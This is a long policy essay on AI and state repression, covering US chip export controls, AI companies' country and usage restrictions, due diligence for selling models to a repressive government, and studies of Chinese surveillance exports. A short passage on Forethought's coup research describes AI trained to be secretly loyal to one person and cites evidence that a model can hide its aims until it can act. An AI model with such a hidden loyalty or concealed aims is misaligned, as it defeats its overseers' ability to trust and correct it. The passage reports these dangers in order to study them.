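American chip controls have a different purpose. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as part of an effort since October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI. The controls depend as much on where a company has its headquarters as on where the chips go. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm that is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or has its ultimate parent there. More than twenty countries are under embargo, including China, Iran, North Korea and Sudan.

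The controls sometimes allow sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, replaced the presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China with case-by-case review. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers to stop unauthorised remote use, and military uses remain prohibited. A Chinese maker of censorship software that was not on the Entity List could, in principle, meet all of these conditions.

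Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries without importing any. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or later moves them on, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in an embargoed country or Macau, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (the measure used in US chip rules), or about 760 H200s. Operators must add together data centres that they have linked to work as one. Those already serving such customers above the threshold have ninety days to get a licence.

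Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing is involved, not on how the customer uses the chips. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) cited national security and did not mention human rights. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers with American parent companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere. Repression was not the issue in Brazil, which is a democracy.

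The new rule also formally abolished the Biden-era export control on model files, which the Trump administration had already shelved. The companies that make a model therefore largely decide who may use it.

### What AI companies refuse

AI companies restrict access by place and by use. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where they offer their services. Both lists include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but not China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported places such as China, wherever those companies operate.

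AI companies' rules about use apply to customers everywhere. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid police from using its services for real-time biometric identification in public places. They also forbid social scoring and predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of their personal traits. Anthropic's policy has barred customers from tracking people's location or communications without their consent, and from identifying content for a government to censor.

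These bans address the harm that worries the invented country's journalists more directly than any chip rule does. They apply to elected governments as well as dictatorships, and they can restrict the police without restricting the health ministry. But a company writes, interprets and can change them, and it may negotiate exceptions for governments it trusts.

### Chips for the Gulf

In Xinjiang, the same export controls can serve both human rights and national security, since a camera company that equips detention camps may also supply the Chinese army, but in the Gulf the two purposes conflict. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not under US arms embargoes, so the remote-access rule does not limit how much computing power a company based in Riyadh can rent. Physical shipments do need a licence, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000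 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each of two companies, Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the Emirates, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

For an official worried about China, this is a sensible bargain, because the chips stay under American supervision and the Gulf states have less reason to buy from Huawei. An official worried about the safety of Saudi dissidents would ask who may use the chips and for what, and might well refuse the licence. Even a strict licence that requires guards, inspections and proof that no chip has reached China can leave the Saudi interior ministry free to use the chips.

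Amodei is ambivalent about large data centres in undemocratic countries. He considers these countries less dangerous than China because they do not develop frontier models, though he notes that their governments could seize the machines. He grants that building there might help democracies compete with China, but advises caution about putting very large sites where the rule of law is weak. Anthropic itself took investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in 2025, which is harder to explain for someone who objects to repression itself than for someone who cares only about the rivalry with China.

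### The charge of hypocrisy

The magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other. It objects that he describes the terrible power of AI systems while supplying them to the American military. The technology news site The Decoder points out that Claude runs on classified government networks through partners including the software company Palantir, which the US immigration service uses to track down migrants. The Decoder grants that this does not fundamentally contradict Amodei's stated limits, but warns that his products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

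Amodei ranks democracies second among the governments and companies he worries about, after China but ahead of every other autocracy, because AI tools need so few operators that officials could get around the usual safeguards. He would let democracies use AI for defence except where it would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries", and he regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as wholly illegitimate. In June he proposed that American law bar the government from buying bulk personal data from private companies for domestic surveillance and give anyone facing government action a right to AI as capable as the government's own.

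Selling chips to the Chinese government would be unwise even if the United States were hypocritical. Hypocrisy does more damage to the coalition and the taboo, because both depend on other countries believing that the rules bind everyone. At present the United States writes the most important rules based on its own security. Digital repression is also rising in the United States, according to the scores described earlier. If the coalition could not suspend its most powerful member, it would in practice be an alliance against China, whatever its standards on repression.

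### Citizens who lose access too

Blocking a country's internet addresses cuts off its dissidents along with its police. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined giving everyone an AI version of Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević. Dictators would not be able to block or censor it. But his company offers no service in China or Russia, where people might want it most.

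Popović co-founded CANVAS, which trains nonviolent movements. Cevallos, a colleague there, reports in *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (2025) that Latin American media organisations used two AI-generated newsreaders to cover Venezuela after the disputed 2024 election, so that no reporter had to show their face. Other groups use AI to sort evidence of abuses or detect spyware on their phones. But activists often don't get the resources to use a technology until a year or more after it becomes widely available. In a CANVAS survey of activists and partners, 97.1% wanted to learn more about using AI in their work, though these respondents were likely to be interested anyway.

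Cevallos also lends some support to the case for denial by accepting that states will always have more money, data and computing power. Selling the same model to activists and the secret police does not make them equal, because only the police have everyone's phone records to feed into it.

How much citizens lose depends on the kind of denial. The remote-access rule hardly affects them, because activists don't rent 760 advanced chips. The Entity List names organisations, so it doesn't cover a student in Xinjiang. Company country lists do the most harm, though a company that opened its service to individuals would struggle to distinguish a dissident from an officer with a private email address. The US has tried to preserve citizens' access under sanctions before. In September 2022, as protests over the death of Mahsa Amini spread, the US Treasury widened an exemption from its Iran sanctions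 so that American companies could offer Iranians more communication tools, including social media and video calls. AI companies could offer ordinary accounts on similar terms and refuse bulk access to government bodies.

### Answers to the test case

Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". That exception would justify a direct line to the country's laboratories and health officials for reporting dangerous incidents, but not a vote in the testing network. ASPI found that the Chinese government defines AI safety in a way that puts the regime's security above human wellbeing, and a government that jails journalists under a cybercrime law might push the network's definition in the same direction.

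The proposed safety office would have the power to demand information from companies, which could help someone identify the author of an anonymous post. An advocate of denial would refuse to fund the office while it might report to the interior ministry. Even if it were under the science ministry, the advocate would probably want the law to bar it from sharing data with the police before funding it. Advising hospitals carries much less risk, and a donor could fund that separately.

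The company should refuse to give the police access to its frontier model, even if officers then download a weaker one. People would disagree about whether the civil service should have access. A strict advocate of denial would refuse it too, because a single decree could give the police the civil service's accounts. Under Amodei's June proposal, the government could be offered access in return for accepting limits on surveillance.

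Existing law would give the company little guidance. The invented country is not under an arms embargo and wants an online service, not chips. A general language model is also not specially designed for covert surveillance. Of the rules above, only the company's own ban on surveillance uses would stop the sale to the police.

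## The case for conditions and for stronger checks on the state

Donors and companies that would help the invented country's hospitals but not its police already treat parts of its government differently. Supporters of conditional engagement make this a general rule. They judge each agency and each use separately, provide what they approve, and keep the ability to cut off a recipient that abuses it. Others doubt that anyone can supervise an interior ministry from abroad. They would rather strengthen whatever can restrain the government, including courts, legislatures, journalists, exiled critics and AI systems built to refuse certain orders.

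Some evidence supports judging uses rather than countries. The features that make an AI system useful for repression, such as merged databases and gaps in oversight, "do not map neatly to regime type", according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They also don't depend on especially accurate or advanced AI, so a company can't assume an older product is harmless.

### One request, step by step

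Companies, UN agencies and aid donors each have their own rules for human rights due diligence. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover companies that design, deploy or adopt AI, according to UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026). UN agencies that support national police and armies must follow a policy that the United Nations (2013) sent to its member states. Donors have the *Donor Principles for Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023) from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promote human rights online. Thirty-eight of those governments endorsed the principles, according to Digital Watch's *Donor Principles for the Digital Age* (2023).

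Suppose the AI company applies all these rules to the request for a frontier model for the civil service and the police. It first finds out who the users would be. The contract would be with a state computing agency, which would give accounts to other offices. The US State Department's voluntary 2020 guidance on selling surveillance-capable products to foreign governments has eight steps and a list of red flags, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. ArentFox Schiff's *US State Department Seeks Feedback on Amorphous Human Rights Due Diligence* reports that an earlier draft advised sellers to examine distributors and resellers as well as end users. So the company asks for a list of every office that would hold accounts. The list includes the health ministry, the tax authority and the police, and the company treats each as a separate customer.

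Next it checks each office's record. Under the UN policy, officials ask whether the recipient has committed grave violations, punished the people responsible, and done anything to prevent a repeat. For a police or army unit, grave violations include torture, summary killings and enforced disappearances on a significant scale. They also include repeated human rights violations by a significant number of the unit's members, and having a senior commander under well-founded suspicion of serious crimes.

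UN officials could disagree about whether the invented police are doing routine law enforcement or have committed a ten-year pattern of violations. Officers arrest journalists, but courts convict the journalists under a law that parliament passed, and nobody has reported torture. This threshold was written for help such as training, logistics and joint operations, and it is probably too high for software that finds critics. The State Department's draft is more useful because it also has sellers compare a country's surveillance laws and practices with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects privacy and free expression.

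The health ministry has a good record, but the police may get access to what it receives, either by decree or through staff who lend them logins or run searches for them. The company therefore checks whether any law keeps the police out of health data, and how easily the government could repeal it. Under the Freedom Online Coalition's principles, donors should fund digital technology only where they can protect against misuse, and should combine such projects with help on matters like data protection law. The coalition's *Rights-Respecting Digital Public Infrastructure Principles* (2025) apply similar thinking to the shared digital systems that public services run on.

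The company can then design the service around the risks. It could give named health staff a tool that summarises clinic reports, with no way to upload a bulk file of private messages. It should also consult the people the service might harm. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that can't consult them directly should ask independent experts, including human rights defenders, and its reporting must not put anyone in danger. Local journalists might be arrested for meeting the company, so it could talk to exiled ones instead.

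Monitoring is harder. UN agencies can draw on regular reports from the organisation's human rights, refugee and children's offices, and on local networks that protect civilians. A company can use its own logs, unless the contract forbids keeping them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no record of what officials ask or what the model answers. A ministry has good reasons to want this for patient records. As a compromise, the company could record who logged in, when, and for what kind of task, while an independent auditor checks a sample of the questions and answers. The company should reassess the deal periodically and whenever conditions change, such as when tension rises before an election.

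Finally, the company needs to decide in advance what would make it stop. UN officials who receive reliable information about grave violations must first raise them with the authorities, and suspend support to the offending units if the violations continue. Companies have more discretion. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should use whatever leverage it has to change the recipient's behaviour, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider leaving if it can't, taking into account the harm that leaving would do. The contract might therefore provide for closing a single office's accounts if the police use them, and for ending the whole deal if the government refuses an audit or merges health and police data.

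Cutting off a customer after misuse is sometimes too late. If the police use a model to compile a list of the president's critics, they still have the list after the company ends their access. The Guiding Principles give priority to preventing the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. A company that engages conditionally would therefore refuse to supply the police at all but supply the health ministry under supervision.

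Due diligence also changes the company's legal position. Under the usual international standard, aiding a crime means knowingly giving practical assistance that has a substantial effect, according to the commentary on the Guiding Principles. A company that investigates, finds abuse and keeps selling will struggle to claim that it did not know. Since October 2024, European Commission guidelines have also advised exporters of surveillance products on when to alert the licensing authority, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

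### Leverage and inspection

A supplier's threat to withdraw its service deters a government only if the government expects to lose more than it gains from misuse. Suppose, in made-up units, that the service is worth 40 to the government and misusing it is worth another 10. If the government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the supplier will notice and cut it off, its expected loss is 8, which is less than the gain. At one in two, the expected loss is 20, which is enough to deter misuse. But if a rival's product could replace three-quarters of the service, the government would lose only 10 by being cut off, and the expected loss at one in two would fall to 5, which is too little. Conditions therefore need both a good chance of detection and a product that is hard to replace.

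Repressive governments can make misuse hard to detect because they control visas, buildings and official records, and they may have jailed the reporters who would otherwise expose it. Conditions on paper can even help these governments, which could show critics a signed contract as proof of restraint. *From Democracies to Autocracies* lists "symbolic safeguards" among the six characteristics of authoritarianism that AI systems can further.

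Supporters of conditional engagement reply that suppliers can gain leverage, for example by offering training or by acting together. If all the leading AI companies demanded the same audit, the government would have fewer alternatives. A model that runs on the supplier's computers is also easier to supervise than a camera, because the supplier can see some of its use and switch it off the same day. Outsiders who refuse to engage also lose influence. The UN policy requires officials to consider how giving or withholding support would affect their influence over the recipient.

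That last argument is easy to abuse. Officials who want a programme to continue can always say that leaving would cost them influence, so abuse becomes a reason to stay. The Guiding Principles partly guard against this, since a company that stays while abuse continues should be able to show what it is doing to address it and accept any reputational, financial or legal consequences. Whether donors leave when they should has to be judged from the record of past aid.

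### Orders that nobody refuses

Conditions cover only what outsiders supply, so they can't govern what happens inside a state once AI does much of its work. The case for stronger checks starts from this limit. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some military commanders refused orders. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks their refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

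Amodei saw the loss of such people as a reason to keep AI from autocracies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies the same worry to every country, including democracies, and focuses on how governments and companies build and control AI. The simplest danger is that AI systems will replace soldiers and officials, and that engineers will train those systems to obey one person. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because militaries and the public will want systems that obey the law. But a head of state often formally commands the armed forces and can demand obedience. Designers may not know what a system should do when orders conflict with the law, and in a war or an emergency they may not have time to work it out.

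Forethought describes two further dangers. A company executive or official could train AI to be secretly loyal to them and to pass that loyalty on to the next generation of systems, including military ones. Or a few people could keep the strongest tools for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves. Some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions that stopped other forces from intervening, so a ruler would not need to automate the whole army.

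For a government that is already repressive, the more immediate danger is probably the use of AI in administrative work. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. The invented country's police can investigate only so many people under the cybercrime law, but with AI they could check every post in the country and prosecute people for those the president dislikes. AI could also replace officials in bodies that exist to restrain the president, such as the electoral commission.

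The military version of the argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and cyberattack, and on robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought supports it mainly with reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, though researchers have shown experimentally that a model can hide its aims until it can act on them. The office version requires much less advanced technology, since current models can already read posts and draft charges. The main safeguards Forethought proposes would face particular problems under a repressive government.

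| Danger | Forethought's main safeguards | Problem under a repressive government |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | Train it to follow the law, and divide command of military AI among several people | The leader may control the law and choose the commanders |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Independent audits of models, training data and code, and several suppliers for military AI | The government may choose the auditors or keep them out |
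| A few people holding the strongest AI | Share capabilities with auditors, legislators and other independent bodies | The ruling party may control them all |

Forethought acknowledges that it wrote its safeguards for democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply more widely. It also acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but replies that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that some leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. It adds that leaders who don't know who will end up with such power have reason to support limits on it. The point about suppliers is the most useful when the government is repressive, because a foreign company can train a model to refuse certain orders before any official uses it, and the refusals should last as long as the company runs the model. The argument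 from uncertainty is much weaker in that case, because an entrenched ruler has a good idea of who will hold power.

"Follow the law" is also the wrong instruction for a model used by the hypothetical police, because their arrests are lawful under the cybercrime act. Forethought later left open which laws such systems should follow, but suggested that at minimum they should not help undermine the constitutional order. That minimum might stop a president from cancelling an election, but it would not protect a reporter from prosecution. A company could instead tell its model to follow human rights treaties, but it would then have to explain why a foreign firm was overruling an elected parliament.

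### Overseers inside the state

Most of Forethought's later proposals concern the United States. Forethought would require agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as official records, with software that flags suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees. It would let national security whistleblowers speak to Congress, and give Congress's audit office more capacity to examine AI in national security. It also wants legislators and judges to use AI so that they can keep up with the agencies they oversee. It argues that AI systems should be easier to audit than officials, because the systems write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search.

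In a repressive state, an independent body would have to hold the logs. If the interior ministry had them, it could identify and punish civil servants who had asked the model whether an order was legal. The invented country still has elections, so its parliament may include opposition members. A foreign donor could pay for technical staff for them or for an audit office that reports to parliament.

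Teo and Bukovska (2025) give similar advice in *Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the German aid agency GIZ. They suggest helping democratic and semi-democratic governments write AI policies and publish registers of every government AI system, with information on how citizens can hold officials accountable. They warn against copying the EU's AI Act without considering whether a country has the courts and regulators that make it work. In authoritarian countries, they would add funding for independent groups that document AI abuses, including companies' role in them. An elected government that jails its opponents does not fit neatly into either category, and a donor there may need both approaches.

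### Tools for citizens

People outside government can also use technical defences. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) proposes that machine-learning researchers focus much more on protecting privacy, explaining AI decisions, and giving citizens tools to evade surveillance.

Their main privacy method, differential privacy, adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. A method M has this property, at a strength called ε, if for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S:

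Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, adding or removing one patient's record can't make any published result more than about 1.11 times as likely. The health ministry could publish figures on HIV by district without exposing individual patients. But the protection depends on whoever processes the data, and police who hold the raw records have no reason to add noise. Differential privacy would help most if the ministry released only protected figures and police could not get the underlying records. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that neither this method nor encryption can stop a government from making people install cameras.

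Better explanations of AI decisions would help defendants in court. A lawyer might be able to prove that a police risk score depended on a client's ethnicity, but a judge would have to be willing to act on the proof. Evasion tools don't require any official's cooperation. An activist could slightly alter a photo so facial recognition fails to match it, or disguise the pattern of a phone's internet traffic. Barez and colleagues warn that such tools may stop working when the police update their software, that platforms may ban them as malware, and that disadvantaged people may benefit least.

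Barez and colleagues answer the objection that states will always win this arms race by arguing that even partial failures make repression more expensive or create doubt in court. They point to PGP, which encrypts email, and Tor, which hides what people do online, as cheap tools that gave citizens more power. They expect people to run more capable models on their own devices, where no company or ministry holds a record of their questions. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trials with activists, so the number of arrests such tools would prevent is unknown.

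Public pressure can still matter under heavy surveillance. In November 2022, people across China protested against the government's covid restrictions, some holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced its biggest easing of the rules since the pandemic began. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the Journal of Democracy, also cites economic and administrative strain, so the protests were probably not the only cause of the easing.

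### When foreign help is dangerous

Independent groups are easier to shut down than ministries. A 2012 Russian law required organisations that took foreign money and engaged in broadly defined political activity to register as "foreign agents". In 2021 the Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, the country's best-known human rights group, for breaking the labelling rules. From 2009 to 2019, Ethiopia barred groups that got more than 10% of their money from abroad from working on human rights. Under such laws, a grant can be used as evidence to convict the person it was meant to help. Teo and Bukovska also say that state control can hamper support for civil society.

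Supporters answer that they can choose safer forms of help. Free security tools that anyone can download leave no list of grant recipients for the police to find. Exiles can often accept money that colleagues at home can't, and can do some of the same work. The Syrian Archive preserves more than three million videos of the war as evidence for future trials. Teo and Bukovska think AI could speed up the sorting while people check the results. Under the Freedom Online Coalition's principles, donors should also budget for their partners' digital security and look for flexible ways to help in an emergency.

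Supporting exiles and making secret grants both have drawbacks. Exiles lose touch with events at home, and their government may pursue them abroad or arrest their relatives. Secret grants protect recipients until someone discovers the money, which then seems to confirm the government's story of a foreign plot. Local groups are usually the best judges of these risks, so donors should let them decide whether to take the money. Support is also unreliable. In a 2023 discussion summarised by Digital Watch, participants worried that the Open Society Foundations, a major private funder, might withdraw. They also worried about countries with few independent groups to support.

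### How each side would answer the requests

Supporters of conditional engagement would offer the country a seat in the testing network on stated terms. They would ask for engineers from the science ministry rather than the interior ministry, limit those engineers to work that the police could not easily adapt, and specify what would lead to suspension. Supporters of stronger checks would ask for an independent researcher or a member of the national human rights commission to attend as well. They would also want the network to test whether models refuse to help a leader seize power.

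Whether money for the safety office needs a full risk assessment would depend on which ministry houses it. The UN policy counts programmatic support to the civilian authorities directly responsible for the police as support to security forces, so funding an office in the interior ministry would require the assessment. Funding the same office in the science ministry would not, unless the money made the police more capable. A donor who favors conditions could therefore fund the science ministry, forbid data sharing with the police, and pay in stages. The donor could also help draft a data protection law straight away, since the policy doesn't cover advice on human rights legislation. Supporters of stronger checks would first fund parliament's auditors and independent groups able to monitor the office.

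Supporters of conditions and of stronger checks would both refuse to give the police the frontier model. A company that sets conditions would supply the health ministry but consider the tax authority separately, because a government can use tax audits to punish its critics. People who want stronger checks would insist on built-in refusals and on logs held by an independent body. They would also offer accounts and security training to newsrooms and defence lawyers.

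A donor can try to do all of this at once, but the government may threaten to close the clinic project unless the donor stops funding exiled journalists. If the donor refused and the government carried out its threat, patients would lose care. Donors could reduce the risk by having separate organisations run the two programmes. If the government still made them choose, supporters of conditional engagement would be more inclined to keep the clinics open, and supporters of stronger checks would be more inclined to keep funding the journalists.

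## Does imported surveillance technology increase repression?

Refusing to sell surveillance equipment, attaching conditions to the sale or auditing the buyer is worthwhile only if the equipment changes what the buyer does. Repressive governments buy a lot of this equipment, and there are two possible explanations. The equipment may let officials find and punish people they would otherwise have missed. Or a government that has already decided to crack down may buy equipment as part of the effort, in which case arrests would rise after the purchase even if the equipment were never used. Both explanations probably apply in most cases, so a donor or export official needs to know how much repression the equipment adds.

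### From a camera to an arrest

A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence and security site, lists six techniques of digital repression: surveillance, censorship, social manipulation and harassment, cyberattacks, internet shutdowns, and the persecution of people for what they do online. Surveillance usually leads to repression in several steps. For example, a camera films a student at a march, or an intercept captures the message in which she invited her friends. Software or an officer matches the face or the phone to her name, and the police detain her or her university expels her. Her friends hear about it and stay at home next time, so the government deters them without having to identify them.

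Any step in this chain can fail. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, which made the footage less useful. Police may have clear footage but no database of faces, or nobody with time to look. Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* cites research by Feldstein on several governments that imported tools of digital repression and then struggled to use them. A judge may release the student. The last step can happen even when the equipment is broken, because it depends on what people believe, and a passer-by can't tell whether a camera is working.

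Censorship and shutdowns don't require most of these steps. They stop people from coordinating without identifying anyone, although a government that cuts the internet also loses access to the messages it was reading.

An imported product should therefore add most where it fixes the weakest step. Facial recognition, for example, is much more useful to a police force that has cameras everywhere but can't identify the people they film than to one that already knows every activist in town.

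### The evidence from inside China

The best evidence that the technology can work comes from China's own police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial recognition firms, to track each prefecture, the level of government below the province, by quarter. After a quarter with about 18 more events than usual, a prefecture's police signed about 0.7 more of these contracts than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter.

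A fast-growing city might have more protests and a bigger police budget without one causing the other, so the economists also used weather to estimate the effect of unrest. When unrest was breaking out elsewhere in China, local weather, such as thunder and rain, helped predict whether a prefecture would have some too. Thunder on the day of a protest does not normally affect police budgets, so purchases that follow weather-driven unrest are probably a response to the unrest. Estimated this way, the response was larger, at about 1.2 or 1.3 contracts.

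Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy the technology where protests are common, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. The study instead measured how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest. The increase was about a quarter smaller in prefectures where the police's stock of facial recognition contracts was one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) above the mean. It was about half as large where police had built up both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which is consistent with footage being of little use to police who can't identify the people in it.

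The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to nearly half. The weather was random, but the stock of technology was not, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may also have had more energetic police, better informers or richer governments. However, facial recognition contracts signed by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had no significant effect on unrest, and the result barely changed after accounting for past police hiring. These checks make a causal effect plausible, though they can't rule out every difference between police forces. The study counts events reported in the news, so it doesn't show how many people the police arrested or how many stayed home out of fear.

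Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. This partly supports Amodei's fear that AI will let rulers repress with fewer helpers, although the departments still employed officers.

Firms that won a police contract after unrest also produced about ten more software products over the next two years, a rise of nearly half, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Chinese police demand thus helped create the products that other governments now buy.

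### Who buys, and when

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements and news reports for sales of surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. They found 1,636 deals from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the exporter in 250 deals and the United States in 215. The researchers compared these sales with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, because some pairs of countries trade more of everything.

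China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after accounting for its sales of other technologies. American sales showed no such bias. Chinese aid didn't explain the difference. Neither did the bans that IBM, Microsoft and Google placed on some of their sales, since the pattern existed before the first ban in 2018.

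The timing of purchases is more direct evidence about cause. In a year when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation above normal, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. These countries also bought more Chinese weapons in those years, but Chinese investment in their construction projects didn't change. Surveillance AI purchases did not rise in the years before unrest, and mature democracies did not buy more when they had unrest. The margins of error are wide enough that the true effect on surveillance AI purchases could be close to zero. The measure of unrest is also broad, since it counts investigations and expressions of disapproval along with riots. But if the finding holds, it supports the view that governments buy the technology because they already want more control.

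Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of unrest later saw a larger fall in the quality of their elections, measured by factors such as harassment of the opposition and media bias. Beraja and colleagues suggest that both the imports and the fall may result from a government's move towards tighter control, and they don't claim that one caused the other. Imports of American surveillance AI had a similar but less certain association with falling election quality, so the supplier's nationality may matter less than the buyer's plans.

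One of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest later became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 below the median. Even if imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

The deals come from public sources, so the data exclude whatever buyers and sellers kept secret. Firms publicise sales to repressive governments, including an American firm's deal with Kuwait, but nobody publicises the interception of a rival candidate's phone calls. Prices are available for only about 5% of the deals.

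### What followed Huawei's projects

Carter and Carter study the effect of imports more directly. They used a record of 153 projects, worth roughly $1.6 billion, in which the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei supplied 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Most of the money went to communications equipment, which can include boxes that inspect internet traffic and block parts of it. Researchers have found Huawei's boxes in 72 countries, and governments have used them for censorship in at least 18 of those, so owning the equipment doesn't determine how a government uses it.

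The hard part is estimating how repressive a buyer would have become without the purchase. Carter and Carter use a statistical method to find the patterns that digital repression followed over time in countries that received nothing from Huawei. They then measure how closely each buyer followed those patterns before its purchase, using at least five years of data, and project how repressive it would have become without the purchase. The estimated effect is the difference between the buyer's actual record and this projection.

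The measures of repression were V-Dem's ratings by country specialists, which also underlie Feldstein's index. In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring rose after Huawei's projects by 20% to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. On filtering in 2021, the average autocracy scored about the same as Uganda and the average democracy about the same as Canada or Germany, so the effect was like moving about a fifth to a quarter of the way from Canada to Uganda. Arrests for online content rose by about 10% of the gap. Ten years after the first project, the estimated effect on shutdowns had reached about 35%. In democracies, all the changes were small, at around 3%, and some were decreases.

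Specialists who see many Chinese companies in a country might assume that repression has increased. Carter and Carter therefore checked whether other Chinese transfers, such as aid and weapons, had the same apparent effect. They found that neither those transfers nor a general spread of internet and phone connections did.

Selection bias is also less of a problem here than with facial recognition. Huawei's projects went mostly to populous and poorer countries that already received Chinese aid. Once Carter and Carter controlled for such factors, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get a project, and countries with a recent coup attempt were no more likely than others. A government that buys a phone network because it is cheap probably isn't preparing for a crackdown.

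But the method uses a buyer's past to predict its future, so it can't account for a change of mind. If a president decides in the same year to modernise the network and silence his critics, the estimate attributes the results of both decisions to Huawei. This is a bigger concern for the rise in shutdowns, because a government can often cut the internet just by ordering phone companies to do it. However, the effects generally took a year or two to appear and then held steady or grew slightly, as one would expect if officials had to install the equipment and learn to use it. The study is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that Huawei's projects added to repression in autocracies. It provides little evidence about cameras, because none of its four measures covers them, and it can't distinguish a surveillance centre from a training course except by price.

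Costa Rica shows why democracies may differ. It was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei technology, and in 2018 its president quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential data from other government bodies. Prosecutors raided his offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, and he closed the unit. Among democracies, those with active civic groups, working courts and a free press were less likely to use Huawei's projects for repression. Where these were weak, governments tended to shut down the internet and monitor social media rather than arrest people.

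### Uganda and Zambia

Cross-country averages can't show what happened in any one police station. There is an unusually detailed account from Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni has been president since 1986, but the parties dispute it.

In 2018 a Ugandan surveillance unit wanted to read the messages of Robert Kyagulanyi, a singer turned politician known as Bobi Wine. *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents* (Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin, 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that the unit tried to break into his WhatsApp and Skype with Israeli-made spyware and failed. Officers then asked Huawei staff working in their offices for help. A senior officer said the technicians got in within two days. Police read the messages of a WhatsApp group named after Wine's band, blocked the street rallies he was planning, and arrested him and dozens of his supporters.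 Internal police documents identified the engineers by name.

Huawei called the spying claims "unfounded and inaccurate" and said its code of conduct forbids employees to do anything that would compromise customers or end users, according to ITWeb Africa's *Huawei rejects spying allegations in Africa*. SecurityWeek reported that the Ugandan and Zambian governments also denied the report. The newspaper found no collusion between Huawei and the Chinese government, and did not find that Huawei as a company knew of the work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei employees allegedly helped African governments spy on opponents* (2019).

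Zambia's denial is hard to believe. A government spokeswoman called the report malicious, but The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) points out that the ruling party had already boasted about the help on its Facebook page. The party said that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei have managed to track" four anti-government bloggers, whom officers then arrested. No such public admission exists for Uganda, where the allegations are based on police documents and officials' accounts, but a code of conduct is weak evidence against documents that name particular engineers.

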